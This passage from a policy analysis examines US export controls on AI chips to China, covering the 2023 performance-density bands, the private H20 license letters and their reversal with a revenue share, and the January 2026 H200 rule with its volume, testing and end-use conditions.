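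| 3A090.b, first test | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b, second test | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a die area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4. It meets both tests for 3A090.a but neither test for 3A090.b, because its TPP is too high for the first 3A090.b test and its density is too high for the second. The H800 has the same TPP and die area, so the result is the same. The A800 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die area of 826 square millimeters, which gives a density of 6.0. It also narrowly meets both tests for 3A090.a.

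Where the preamble introduces these bands, BIS explained the purpose of a density limit but not how it chose 5.92, 3.2 or 1.6. The first figure can be partly reconstructed, but the other two are harder to explain. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 and a density of 5.92 has a die of 811 square millimeters, almost the same size as the H100's and close to the largest that chipmakers can print. The second test in 3A090.a thus seems to take the density of a maximum-size chip at the old limit and apply it to smaller chips.

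A manufacturer that wants to sell a data-center chip without a license has to lower its density as TPP rises. It can do that by using more silicon for the same performance. Dividing TPP by the density limit gives the die area it needs:

| TPP | Density must be below | Die area must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 1,600 | No limit | No limit |
| Just under 2,400 | 3.2 | 750 mm² |
| Exactly 2,400 | 1.6 | 1,500 mm² |
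| Just under 4,800 | 1.6 | 3,000 mm² |

The last row is the extreme case. Chip-printing equipment can expose about 858 square millimeters at a time, so 3,000 square millimeters requires at least four dies in one package. Such packages are practical. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia, whose dies had often approached this maximum, moved to several dies per chip with its Blackwell design in 2024. The paper also notes that smaller dies generally have fewer defects, which can make a multi-die chip cheaper to produce than one large die.

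Splitting a chip into several dies doesn't change its density, because performance and area are both totaled across the dies. Spreading the same performance over more silicon does lower it. For example, four dies of 760 square millimeters, each with a TPP of 1,190, make a chip with a TPP of 4,760 and a density of 1.57, which needs no license under 3A090. But the same area at the H100's density would have a TPP of about 59,000, so the manufacturer would give up more than nine-tenths of the possible performance. Adding cheaper silicon made with an older process wouldn't help, because that area doesn't count.

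A designer could fill the area with on-chip memory or faster connections, both of which make a chip more useful for AI without raising its TPP. The 2023 bands limit neither. Still, a very large, slow chip would be a strange product to sell under these bands. According to the table, a chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs only 750 square millimeters, which fits on one die, but the requirement doubles at exactly 2,400. A manufacturer with a large single die therefore has a strong reason to keep TPP slightly below 2,400, where the TPP of Nvidia's H20 falls.

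Below 1,600 there is no density limit, so the workaround that BIS described still exists for very small chips. Matching one H100 takes ten such chips, plus the boards, power and connections to run them.

### Notified Advanced Computing

The rule extended the license requirement from China and Macau to a long list of other countries, and it moved more chips above the line. To soften this, BIS created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. It covers two groups of chips, and computers that contain them:

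- chips in 3A090.b, including those made for data centers
- chips in 3A090.a that the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as the RTX 4090

The exception doesn't cover data-center chips in 3A090.a, so exporters could not use it for the H100, A800 or H800. It doesn't apply to military buyers or uses, and it does not override other restrictions on particular companies or end uses.

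An exporter that wants to send an eligible chip to China first needs a written purchase order, except for commercial samples. It then files a notice through BIS's online licensing system. It doesn't need a ruling on the chip's classification, though BIS said one would help. One notice covers all shipments under the same order. BIS and the other export-control agencies have 25 calendar days to review the notice. If nobody objects, the system issues a confirmation number on the twenty-fifth day, and the exporter enters it in the shipping declaration. If the agencies object, the exporter can't use the exception and has to apply for a license.

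This procedure closely resembles the ten-day notice procedure that Congress created for computers in 1997. In both, the sale goes ahead if officials do nothing. An exporter who instead applies for a license to send the same chip to China faces a presumption of denial.

BIS expected 3,000 notices a year. It arranged to tell each exporter the outcome through the online system, but made no arrangement to publish the notices, the number of objections or the reasons for them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agencies blocked most of the sales or almost none, or whether 3A090.b in practice restricts sales or only requires exporters to file a notice.

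One commenter asked that any data BIS published on licensing under the 2022 rule include pending applications, those returned without a decision, and licenses granted with restrictive conditions, along with the review policy that applied to each. BIS pointed to the confidentiality rule in ECRA and said that any data it did release would be accurate. Another comment asked BIS to publish the justifications for its existing electronics and computer controls, or at least show them to its industry technical advisory committees (TACs). BIS said that it tries to share such background with the committees, "particularly during closed TAC sessions". The companies represented there may know why BIS chose 1.6, which others can only guess at.

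### How well the metrics pick out AI chips

Gaming cards also do a great deal of the arithmetic that TPP measures, so BIS exempted chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". It explained that the new limits would otherwise catch more and more ordinary chips as they got faster. The exemption depends on how a manufacturer presents its product, which is not a technical property.

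Three Nvidia products built on the same 609-square-millimeter die design show the effect. The L40, a data-center card, has a TPP of 2,896 and a density of 4.8, so it falls under 3A090.b. The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285, which puts it under 3A090.a even though it is a gaming card. The RTX 4090 D, a gaming card that Nvidia released for China in December 2023, has a TPP of about 4,700 and needs no license under 3A090, although it is over 60 percent faster than the controlled L40 by TPP, BIS's own measure. BIS evidently saw this weakness, because it asked for suggestions on how to define more precisely which chips are "not designed or marketed" for data centers.

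Whether the weakness matters depends on whether anyone would build a large AI system out of gaming cards. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on security hardware that would let countries verify how AI chips are used, argues that governments could probably exempt consumer cards. It accepts that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its best data-center chips, and are arguably better value. But it argues that major companies don't use them at scale, for legal and practical reasons, and that anyone who tried to collect enough of them would be easy to notice. The point about detection is more convincing for a large training cluster than for a few hundred cards that run a finished model.

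BIS used a different measure for chip factories. A contract manufacturer may not know the TPP of the design it is making, so BIS told factories to look for two features they can observe, more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (the fast stacked memory in most data-center AI chips). A chip with both raises a "red flag", and the factory has to assume that the chip probably needs a license for the restricted destinations unless it can establish otherwise. The test is rough, but it doesn't depend on how the chip is marketed, and it includes memory, which the TPP and density bands leave out.

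Del Sozzo and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied Nvidia's data-center chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. They found that 16-bit computing speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and memory bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. Chips' computing speed has therefore grown faster than their ability to bring in data. For a job limited by memory, a chip with half the TPP and the same memory bandwidth may be almost as fast. Running a large language model is often such a job, because the chip has to read the model's weights again for each new piece of text. So a limit on TPP tracks a chip's value for training better than its value for running models, and the difference will grow if the two trends continue.

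At the same growth rates, a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. If the speed of leading chips doubles every 1.43 years, it rises more than fourfold in three years. A threshold that stays at 4,800 therefore covers more products and leaves China further behind the best available chips each year. This widening gap may be intentional. A commenter quoted Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, as rejecting the older policy of staying only a couple of generations ahead, in favor of "as large a lead as possible". BIS agreed that figures like these might need reevaluation over time and said it would review them regularly, but it set no date.

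Del Sozzo and colleagues also estimated that controlled Nvidia chips outperformed uncontrolled ones by a factor of 23.6 under the rules before the policy changes of early 2026, which reduced the factor to 3.54. The first figure is good evidence that the 2023 bands kept legal buyers far behind in arithmetic, though it does not measure the gap in memory.

### Products built to fit the limits

Critics argue that fixed thresholds invite manufacturers to design products that fall just below them. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800 for the 2022 limits, and with the RTX 4090 D and H20 for the 2023 limits.

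Any published limit leaves some products legal, and a company will naturally sell the best of them, so the fact that Nvidia designed chips to fit just under the limits is a fairly weak objection to them. Officials may even want these sales, since a weaker chip can earn revenue for an American company without giving the buyer the capability that the control is meant to deny. The better test of a limit is how much performance a manufacturer has to give up to get below it. In 2022 Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between chips, which its customers could partly work around. To sell a data-center chip below the 2023 limits, it had to remove most of the chip's arithmetic performance.

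Aarne and Petrie write that the revised definition "appears to have successfully covered the relevant chips", and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal circumvention. They make this judgment in passing and did not test the metric, but the smuggling supports it. Buyers who could get equally good chips legally would have little reason to pay smugglers for an H100. They also call the definitions imperfect and say any such thresholds would need continual monitoring and renegotiation.

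Smuggling shows that the controlled chips were better than the legal ones for at least some buyers, but the legal ones could still have been harmful. The H20 had far less processing performance than the H100 but faster memory, and BIS restricted it by letter in April 2025, the month Aarne and Petrie published their assessment.

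## The Nvidia H20: limits set by private letter, then reversed

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the 2023 rule and sold it there without a license until April 2025. That month the US government privately told the company that it needed one because of the chip's fast memory and interconnect. The Trump administration reversed that decision in July, and in August it asked for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. BIS published no rule at any of these steps, so most public information about them comes from securities filings, press reports and officials' remarks.

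### A slow chip with fast memory

The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimeter die as the H100, with much of the arithmetic hardware disabled. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists its speed as 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying either speed in trillions by its bit length gives a TPP of 2,368, and dividing that by the die area gives a performance density of 2.9.

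Both scores fall just below the 2023 bands. On a die this large, the limit that mattered was a TPP of 2,400, and Nvidia kept the chip 32 points below it.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia's chip-to-chip link (GB/s) | 900 | 900 |

The H20 has about one-seventh of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). Its memory is larger and faster than the H100's, and its links to other chips are just as fast, because the 2023 limits didn't cover memory or links.

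### Why memory sets the speed of generating text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip reads the model's weights from memory and performs about two operations with each weight. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights stored as 8-bit numbers, which take up 70 gigabytes. The time per token, in milliseconds, is then:

| Step | H100 | H20 |
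|---|---|---|
| Read 70 GB of weights | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| Perform 140 billion operations | 0.07 | 0.47 |

The chip does both at once, so the slower step limits its speed, and reading memory is slower here by a wide margin. The H20 can produce at most 57 tokens a second and the H100 at most 48. This difference matches the 20 percent advantage in inference (running a trained model) that the Institute for Progress reports for the H20, citing the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis.

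That figure doesn't hold for every kind of inference. A company with many users processes their requests together, so one reading of the weights serves all of them, while the arithmetic grows with each user. In this example, arithmetic becomes the H20's bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users. With 100 users, the H20 needs 47 milliseconds for each step, while the H100 still needs 21. Long conversations make memory speed matter more again, because the chip also has to read stored intermediate results for each user. The H20 is therefore better than an H100 for some inference and much worse for the rest, and TPP alone isn't enough to tell which.

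Inference had also become more important since BIS wrote the 2023 limits. The Institute for Progress points out that models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 improve their answers by generating long stretches of reasoning first. Developers also use inference to generate training data, and they need a lot of it for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A chip that is good at inference can therefore help develop new models as well as run existing ones.

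The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) added high-bandwidth memory to the control list as 3A090.c, on the grounds that it provides the capacity and bandwidth that advanced AI models need. The limit was 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimeter of the memory's area. It applied to memory sold separately but not to memory packaged with a processor, so Nvidia could still ship the H20.

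This exemption had some logic, because a Chinese company such as Huawei can use a separate memory stack to finish its own chip, while the memory in an H20 is permanently attached. But BIS's stated reason for controlling memory stacks was what the memory does for AI models, and it does the same inside an H20. A letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, said the Biden administration "did not finish the job". Members of Congress from both parties had called for tighter chip controls in January and February 2025.

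### The letters of April 2025

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report US companies file on major events, contains the fullest official account. On April 9 the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China and the other D:5 countries, or to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". On April 14 the government added that the requirement would apply indefinitely. Nvidia told investors about it on April 15.

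The notice fits the is-informed power because it was a private instruction to one company, though the filing doesn't reproduce it or call it an is-informed letter. AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), signed a day later, reports a license requirement with the same geographic reach for its MI308 chip. Nellis and Freifeld's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* reports that a Commerce spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that the department was issuing new requirements for the H20, the MI308 and "their equivalents". Neither the two filings nor the spokesperson gave a numerical threshold.

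The numbers came out through Intel's customers. According to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarized and The Sun's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients* carried, Intel had told Chinese clients the week before that a chip would need a license if it reached any of these limits:

- 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth
- 1,100 gigabytes per second of input and output bandwidth
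- 1,700 gigabytes per second for the two combined

If the report is right, some Chinese buyers knew the limits several days before Nvidia's shareholders knew that there was a new requirement.

The H20 has nearly three times the permitted memory bandwidth. Its links, counted as under the 2022 test, total about 1,028 gigabytes per second, just under the second limit. A version with the same links would have needed a memory bandwidth below 672 gigabytes per second to meet the third. These limits are far lower than the wording in Nvidia's filing suggests. A chip with slow links and a memory bandwidth of 2,000 gigabytes per second would need a license by Intel's account, but not by Nvidia's, because it doesn't match the H20's bandwidth. Nvidia may have summarized its notice loosely, or the companies may have received different terms, but outsiders can't tell which without seeing the letters.

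Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* for the quarter to April 2025 lists memory bandwidth among the chip properties that the controls address, but the published tests for processors in 3A090 still didn't include it. A company that had received a letter could design a new product within the limits it set. Reuters reported, partly from an unnamed source, that Nvidia was planning an H20 with less memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China*. A smaller chip designer without a letter had only press reports to go on. Even a law firm's advice to clients, Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China*, attributed the news to the companies' announcements.

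### The supercomputer reason

The government told Nvidia that it was concerned about the risk that buyers would use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Exporters already needed a license if they knew of such a use. The Institute for Progress argued that the pending H20 orders made it likely. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth, or about 1.33 million chips at $12,000 each. Each H20 performs 74 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 2,700 of them reach BIS's 200-petaflop threshold for a supercomputer, and they fit easily within its limit on physical volume. To stay legal, the buyers would have had to divide their chips among almost 500 separate clusters.

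The figure of 74 trillion is for TF32, a format that Nvidia's chips process faster because it has less precision than ordinary 32-bit numbers. The H20 performs 44 trillion operations a second on ordinary 32-bit numbers, which raises the minimum to about 4,500 chips and lowers the number of clusters to about 290. The conclusion still holds, since no company would normally split an order that way. The paper's evidence that Tencent had already built such a system is weaker. It depends partly on instructions for fine-tuning a Tencent model that mention H20s and on an estimate of how long training would have taken on fewer chips.

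The reason still doesn't explain the limits. BIS defines a supercomputer by its computing power and physical volume, while the letters restricted the speed of a chip's memory and links. Nellis and Freifeld sensibly connected the two by noting that fast memory and links make a chip more useful in a large system, but that doesn't explain why the memory limit was 1,400 rather than 1,000 or 3,000.

The best argument for a private letter is speed, but BIS could have acted just as quickly in public, because ECRA lets it issue a rule that takes effect on publication. Speed matters because buyers can rush to stock up before a control takes effect. According to the Institute for Progress, plans for the December 2024 memory control leaked almost six months early, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Advance notice of the H20 limits could have produced a similar rush. BIS had also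 followed earlier letters with rules. In August 2022 the government restricted the A100 and H100 by private notice, and BIS published its chip rule that October.

Secrecy also confused the public debate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, wrote to Lutnick on April 11 to ask for restrictions on the H20, two days after Nvidia had received them. The Institute for Progress published a call for an is-informed letter shortly before Nvidia's disclosure, then had to add a note that it was out of date.

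The financial effects are much better documented than the limits. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice. It warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, but recorded only $4.5 billion because it could reuse some materials. AMD (2025) recorded about $800 million, as it had forecast. These figures are public because securities law requires listed companies, but not privately held ones, to disclose them.

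### The reversal and the 15 percent

On July 14, 2025, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government had assured it of licenses. In its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Nvidia said the government's review began in late July. Its *Form 10-Q* (2025) for that quarter dates the licenses to August. Fortune (2025) puts the first ones in July, but the filing is the better source. The license requirement stayed in place throughout, but officials changed how they judged applications, and BIS published nothing about that change either.

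Officials mostly gave trade reasons for the reversal. Fortune (2025) describes it as part of a trade truce with China, and Lutnick said in July that the H20 was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. He also called the chip Nvidia's fourth-best and argued for keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology. These may be good reasons to sell the H20, but they don't address the concern about supercomputers that the government had raised three months earlier, and the chip's specifications had not changed since then.

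The Financial Times reported on August 10, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. President Trump confirmed it the next day, saying that he had asked Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for 20 percent and that they had settled on 15. Nvidia was more cautious in its filing, writing that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15 percent and that the government had not published a regulation requiring it.

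The arrangement mattered less than it seemed it would in August, partly because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of its annual report of February 2026, puts H20 revenue under the August licenses at about $60 million. Fifteen percent of that is about $9 million, compared with $2.4 billion on the $16 billion of orders reported in April.

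### Whether the government may charge for a license

Critics raised two legal objections. The first rests on ECRA, which says that "no fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The government could answer that a share of later sales is a condition of the license, not a fee for considering the application. That reading is possible, but it would leave the ban with little effect, because an agency could always wait until after approval to collect the money.

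The second objection is constitutional. Article I says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State". In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it was based on the value of the cargo rather than the port services the exporter used. A charge of 15 percent of revenue has the same defect. The government's best reply is probably that TSMC makes the H20 in Taiwan, so a chip shipped straight to China is never exported from an American state. It could also argue that Nvidia agreed to pay, though the agreement was not entirely voluntary because Nvidia could not get a license from any other office.

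The administration mostly defended the arrangement on policy grounds. Trump called the H20 obsolete and said the country should get something in return for letting Nvidia sell it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it raised no national security concerns and presented the revenue share as a model for other industries. Press secretary Karoline Leavitt said on August 12 that Commerce was still working out the legality and mechanics.

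A court may never have had a good opportunity to rule on the revenue share, because Nvidia, the obvious plaintiff, wanted the licenses. Nvidia did warn investors in its filing that a demand for a share of revenue could lead to litigation and help competitors that did not have to pay. For the H200, the administration later used a 25 percent import tariff instead, which avoids the ban on taxing exports.

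### Nvidia's contacts with the White House

Huang met Trump several times in 2025. Trump confirmed a White House meeting on January 31, and Nvidia said in its July announcement that the two had met in Washington that month. Trump's account of bargaining over the percentage shows that Huang negotiated the August terms with him directly.

The evidence about April is weaker. NPR reported on April 9, citing two unnamed sources, that the administration had shelved a plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and promised new investment in the United States. The government notified Nvidia of the restriction that same day, so either the sources were wrong or the administration quickly changed course again. On April 14 Nvidia announced plans to build up to $500 billion of AI servers in the United States over four years, and the government told it the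 same day that the restriction was indefinite.

The public record doesn't show whether Huang's meeting with Trump or the trade talks with China mattered more to the July decision. The meeting came shortly before Nvidia announced the assurance of licenses, but the talks were going on at the same time, and officials pointed to them. The Financial Times also reported, again from unnamed sources, that BIS began issuing licenses two days after Huang met Trump again on August 6.

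### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia argued publicly that China would have advanced AI whatever the United States did. On an earnings call in May 2025, Huang said that the controls assumed China could not make AI chips, an assumption he called clearly wrong. For him, the question was whether one of the world's largest AI markets would run on American platforms. Nvidia's argument was that if Chinese developers could not buy its chips, they would write their software for Chinese ones, and Chinese manufacturers would grow in the protected home market and then compete abroad.

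Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, made the positive side of this case in August. Capital Brief quotes her as saying that Nvidia sells its products for "beneficial commercial use", that every licensed sale would benefit the US economy and US leadership, and that American technology could become the world's standard if American companies could compete for every developer. Nvidia also warns in its filings that it might be unable to design a competitive product that the government would approve, which would shut it out of China's data-center market.

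In 2025, this argument was weakest on the supply of Chinese substitutes. The Institute for Progress cited reports that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, had about 60 percent of the H100's inference performance, and estimated that Huawei had enough stockpiled parts for only about a million of them. It also argued that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so producing chips for China would leave fewer for American buyers. That point is more persuasive for future production than for the H20s already in stock, many of which Nvidia had to write off. Neither point disproves Huang's longer-term claim, since a shortage of American chips gives Chinese companies and their government a stronger reason to invest in replacements.

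In a letter to Lutnick on August 25, the chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) agreed with Nvidia that selling chips directly to Chinese firms could keep them reliant on American hardware. But he warned that chips even moderately better than China's own would help Chinese companies compete with American cloud providers and AI developers. He proposed a cap on China's total AI computing power and a "rolling technical threshold" that would rise as China became able to make better chips itself. Like the lower bound in the 1995 supercomputer study, the threshold would be based on something officials could measure and update. They would need a reliable estimate of what Chinese factories can produce, and outsiders could check the threshold only if the government published that estimate.

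## The January 2026 rule for the H200: limits fitted to named products, and the license records that followed

Less than five months after that letter, BIS published new limits for chips bound for China. It fitted them to two American products, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, and didn't mention what Chinese factories could make.

President Trump decided which chip to sell before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule. Reuters' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025) reports that on December 8, 2025, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with the government collecting 25 percent. BIS released the rule on January 13, 2026, and it took effect two days later. In the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials tied the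 rule directly to the December announcement.

The H200 still needed a license, but applications for China and Macau could now get case-by-case review if the chip was below two limits and the seller met a list of conditions.

### Limits drawn around two chips

| | H200 | MI325X | Chip must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 20,919 | 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,800 | 6,000 | 6,500 |

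The MI325X is 81 points (0.4 percent) below the TPP limit, while the H200 is about 25 percent below it. BIS describes the covered chips in the Federal Register as "the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents", but the MI325X has 32 percent more TPP than the H200 and 25 percent more memory bandwidth. A TPP limit of 16,000 and a memory bandwidth limit of 5,000 GB/s would have been enough to cover the H200 alone, so BIS evidently set the limits to fit AMD's chip.

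BIS gave no technical reason for either number in the rule. It wrote that it wanted to maintain American technological superiority, and that the conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding US capabilities or supply. Those aims would fit a limit of 16,000 or 25,000 equally well. The closest BIS comes to an explanation is naming both products in the preamble as examples of what the limits allow.

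Setting a limit to fit a real product has advantages. Officials know exactly what they are permitting, and they don't need an estimate of Chinese capabilities that they would have to keep secret. The drawback is that the January rule gives no basis for deciding whether to move the limit if, for example, AMD asks to sell a chip with a TPP of 22,000. The 1995 supercomputer study, by contrast, gave reasons for its numbers that someone could recheck a year later and find out of date.

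Outsiders learned of the memory limit in the H20 letters only through press reports. The new rule fixes that problem by publishing its limit. It defines "total DRAM bandwidth" as the combined speed of the chip's connections to all its memory chips (DRAM is the standard type of working memory). A designer can't avoid the limit by moving memory outside the package or using another kind of link, because any memory traffic not counted as interconnect counts as DRAM bandwidth. Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule doesn't limit it.

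The memory bandwidth limit is also more than four times the 1,400 gigabytes per second that Intel reportedly gave its Chinese clients as the licensing threshold in April 2025. The earlier threshold determined whether a chip needed a license at all, while the later limit determines how strictly officials review the application. Still, in April 2025 the government had stopped sales of a chip with a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes per second, and nine months later it was prepared to consider chips with much more memory bandwidth and processing performance. BIS did not discuss the earlier concern about supercomputers.

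A limit fitted to old products can also let in new ones. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H200, combines two dies and has a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000. A version with one die would have about 18,000 and 4,000, below both limits. BIS seems to have anticipated this. The rule's summary restricts the policy to chips "commercially available in the United States at the time of publication", which would exclude any new design. But the amended regulations, which companies have to comply with, don't repeat that restriction. They do limit volume, which makes a chip designed only for China useless for this purpose.

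### The conditions, and who could check them

An applicant has to certify nine things to qualify for case-by-case review. The main ones need very different evidence.

| Condition | Evidence needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is below both limits | A data sheet or a test | Anyone; the testing laboratory |
| China and Macau get no more than half of what US customers got | Shipments by model and country | The seller and BIS |
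| No US order is delayed and no factory capacity diverted | Order books and production schedules | The seller and its manufacturer |
| No military or other prohibited users, including remote ones | The data center's customer records | The Chinese buyer |
| The site is physically secure | A visit | The Chinese buyer |

BIS said it would "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" by whatever methods it considers appropriate. It didn't say which elements are relevant or how often it would check them, and it didn't provide for publishing certifications, test results or shipment counts. Outsiders can therefore check only the first condition.

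#### Half of US sales

The volume limit compares the aggregate TPP of a product sent to China and Macau with that of the same product shipped to customers in the United States for use there. The US total covers shipments from when the product first went on sale to the date of the application. BIS expressed the limit in units in the preamble, but the regulation uses aggregate TPP. The two measures give the same result for a single model, because every unit has the same TPP, but they could differ if one application covered several models.

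For a seller with 1 million chips in American data centers, the limit is 500,000. A chip like the H20 has no US sales to count, so its limit would be zero. The A800, H800 and H20 were all designed for export, and a manufacturer can't repeat that strategy under this rule unless it also sells at least twice as many of the chips in the United States.

The limit is weaker as a cap on China's total computing power. It is based on all U.S. sales since a product's launch, so the H200's limit was already large when the rule took effect. It also applies to each product separately, so a second eligible chip adds its own allowance. Nobody outside the companies and the government can calculate either allowance, because Nvidia and AMD don't publish unit sales by model. BIS could release those figures without revealing anything about a particular customer.

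#### Supply for American customers

The seller must show that exports to China won't delay any existing or new US order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that making chips for China doesn't use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American users.

BIS can check the first part against an order book. The second depends on what a factory would otherwise have made, and it is hard to see how anyone could verify that. TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips on versions of the same process, so an order for H200s uses capacity that could have gone to Blackwell. New H200s for China therefore break this condition almost by definition if American buyers want every chip TSMC can produce, and otherwise the condition has no effect. The condition makes most sense for chips that Nvidia already had in stock.

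#### Customers and remote users

A Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and the seller must describe those procedures to BIS. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must also list the intended remote users that are in, or belong to companies from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. All of this information originally comes from the buyer. US officials could check it through visits, but these would have the same weaknesses as the supercomputer checks of the 1990s.

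Under one clause, a buyer that rents out computing power may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user not disclosed on the license, unless BIS authorizes it. Alibaba rents out computing power and also publishes the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the clause would bar it from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s. This is the only use condition whose violation the public might notice, because a release of weights is visible, but outsiders would still have to establish which chips trained the model.

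#### The laboratory

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses the sample it tests. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and may do so by a letter to an exporter, which would leave no public record.

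In a press release quoted in Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), BIS said that testing would verify a chip's "performance and security". The regulation requires the laboratory only to confirm the chip's processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory size and interconnect bandwidth, and to check that none is above what the application states. That would catch a faster chip sold as an H200, but it would not prevent misuse of a genuine H200, which is what critics of the sales worry about.

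#### Approval before proof

An applicant can apply without the certifications if it promises to submit them before export. BIS can therefore approve a license before anyone has tested a chip, and approval alone doesn't show that the seller met the conditions.

BIS expected the rule to bring in 100 more applications a year and to add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems too short for preparing nine certifications and supporting data on American chip supply. Such estimates are a formality in most federal rules, though, and this one is not a fair measure of how carefully officials review a license.

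### Why the chips travel through the United States

The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States, and TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Nvidia therefore has to bring its chips to the United States, have a sample tested, and then ship them back across the Pacific.

This detour also lets the government tax the chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes a 25 percent duty collected when they enter the country. The duty is separate from the January rule, which doesn't mention it. It replaced the 15 percent revenue share as the government's way of making money from these sales. It is also much easier to defend in court, because the bans on license fees and export taxes don't cover import tariffs.

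A court might still consider the tariff's practical effect. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that the tariff applies to eligible chips imported before shipment to China. These chips enter the United States only because US rules require them to be shipped from there, so a challenger could argue that the tariff is in effect an export tax. The government could reply that the duty is due on arrival, whatever happens to the chips afterwards, and that the chips are foreign-made.

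Outsiders can also follow a tariff more easily than the earlier arrangement, which the government never put into a regulation. A tariff has a stated rate, and customs officials count the goods. They could compare that count with the quantities on each license, but the public can't.

### The argument over the sales

The administration's main argument, as Trump put it, was that the sales would help American companies stay ahead of Chinese chipmakers by reducing demand for Chinese chips. In January, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said more generally that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

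The administration also argued that the chips China would get were generations behind the latest, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). When Trump made his announcement, the H200 was one generation behind Blackwell, and Nvidia's next design, Rubin, was still to come. Tom's Hardware notes that the H200 could still train modern large models. Its age also matters less to a buyer whose alternative is an H20 or a Chinese chip than to an American company that can buy Blackwell.

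Critics spoke against the sales at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing the day after BIS released the rule. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called them a "wrong path" that would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). The same article reports that the White House's top technology adviser defended the policy in testimony.

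The most specific criticism came from Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official. California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* reports his estimate that H200 sales could as much as triple the trajectory of China's AI computing power. He also noted that large Chinese cloud companies expected their computing power to decline over the next two years if they lost access to Nvidia's chips. This counts against the argument that controls mainly speed up China's chip industry, because the buyers themselves didn't expect Chinese chips to fill the gap in time.

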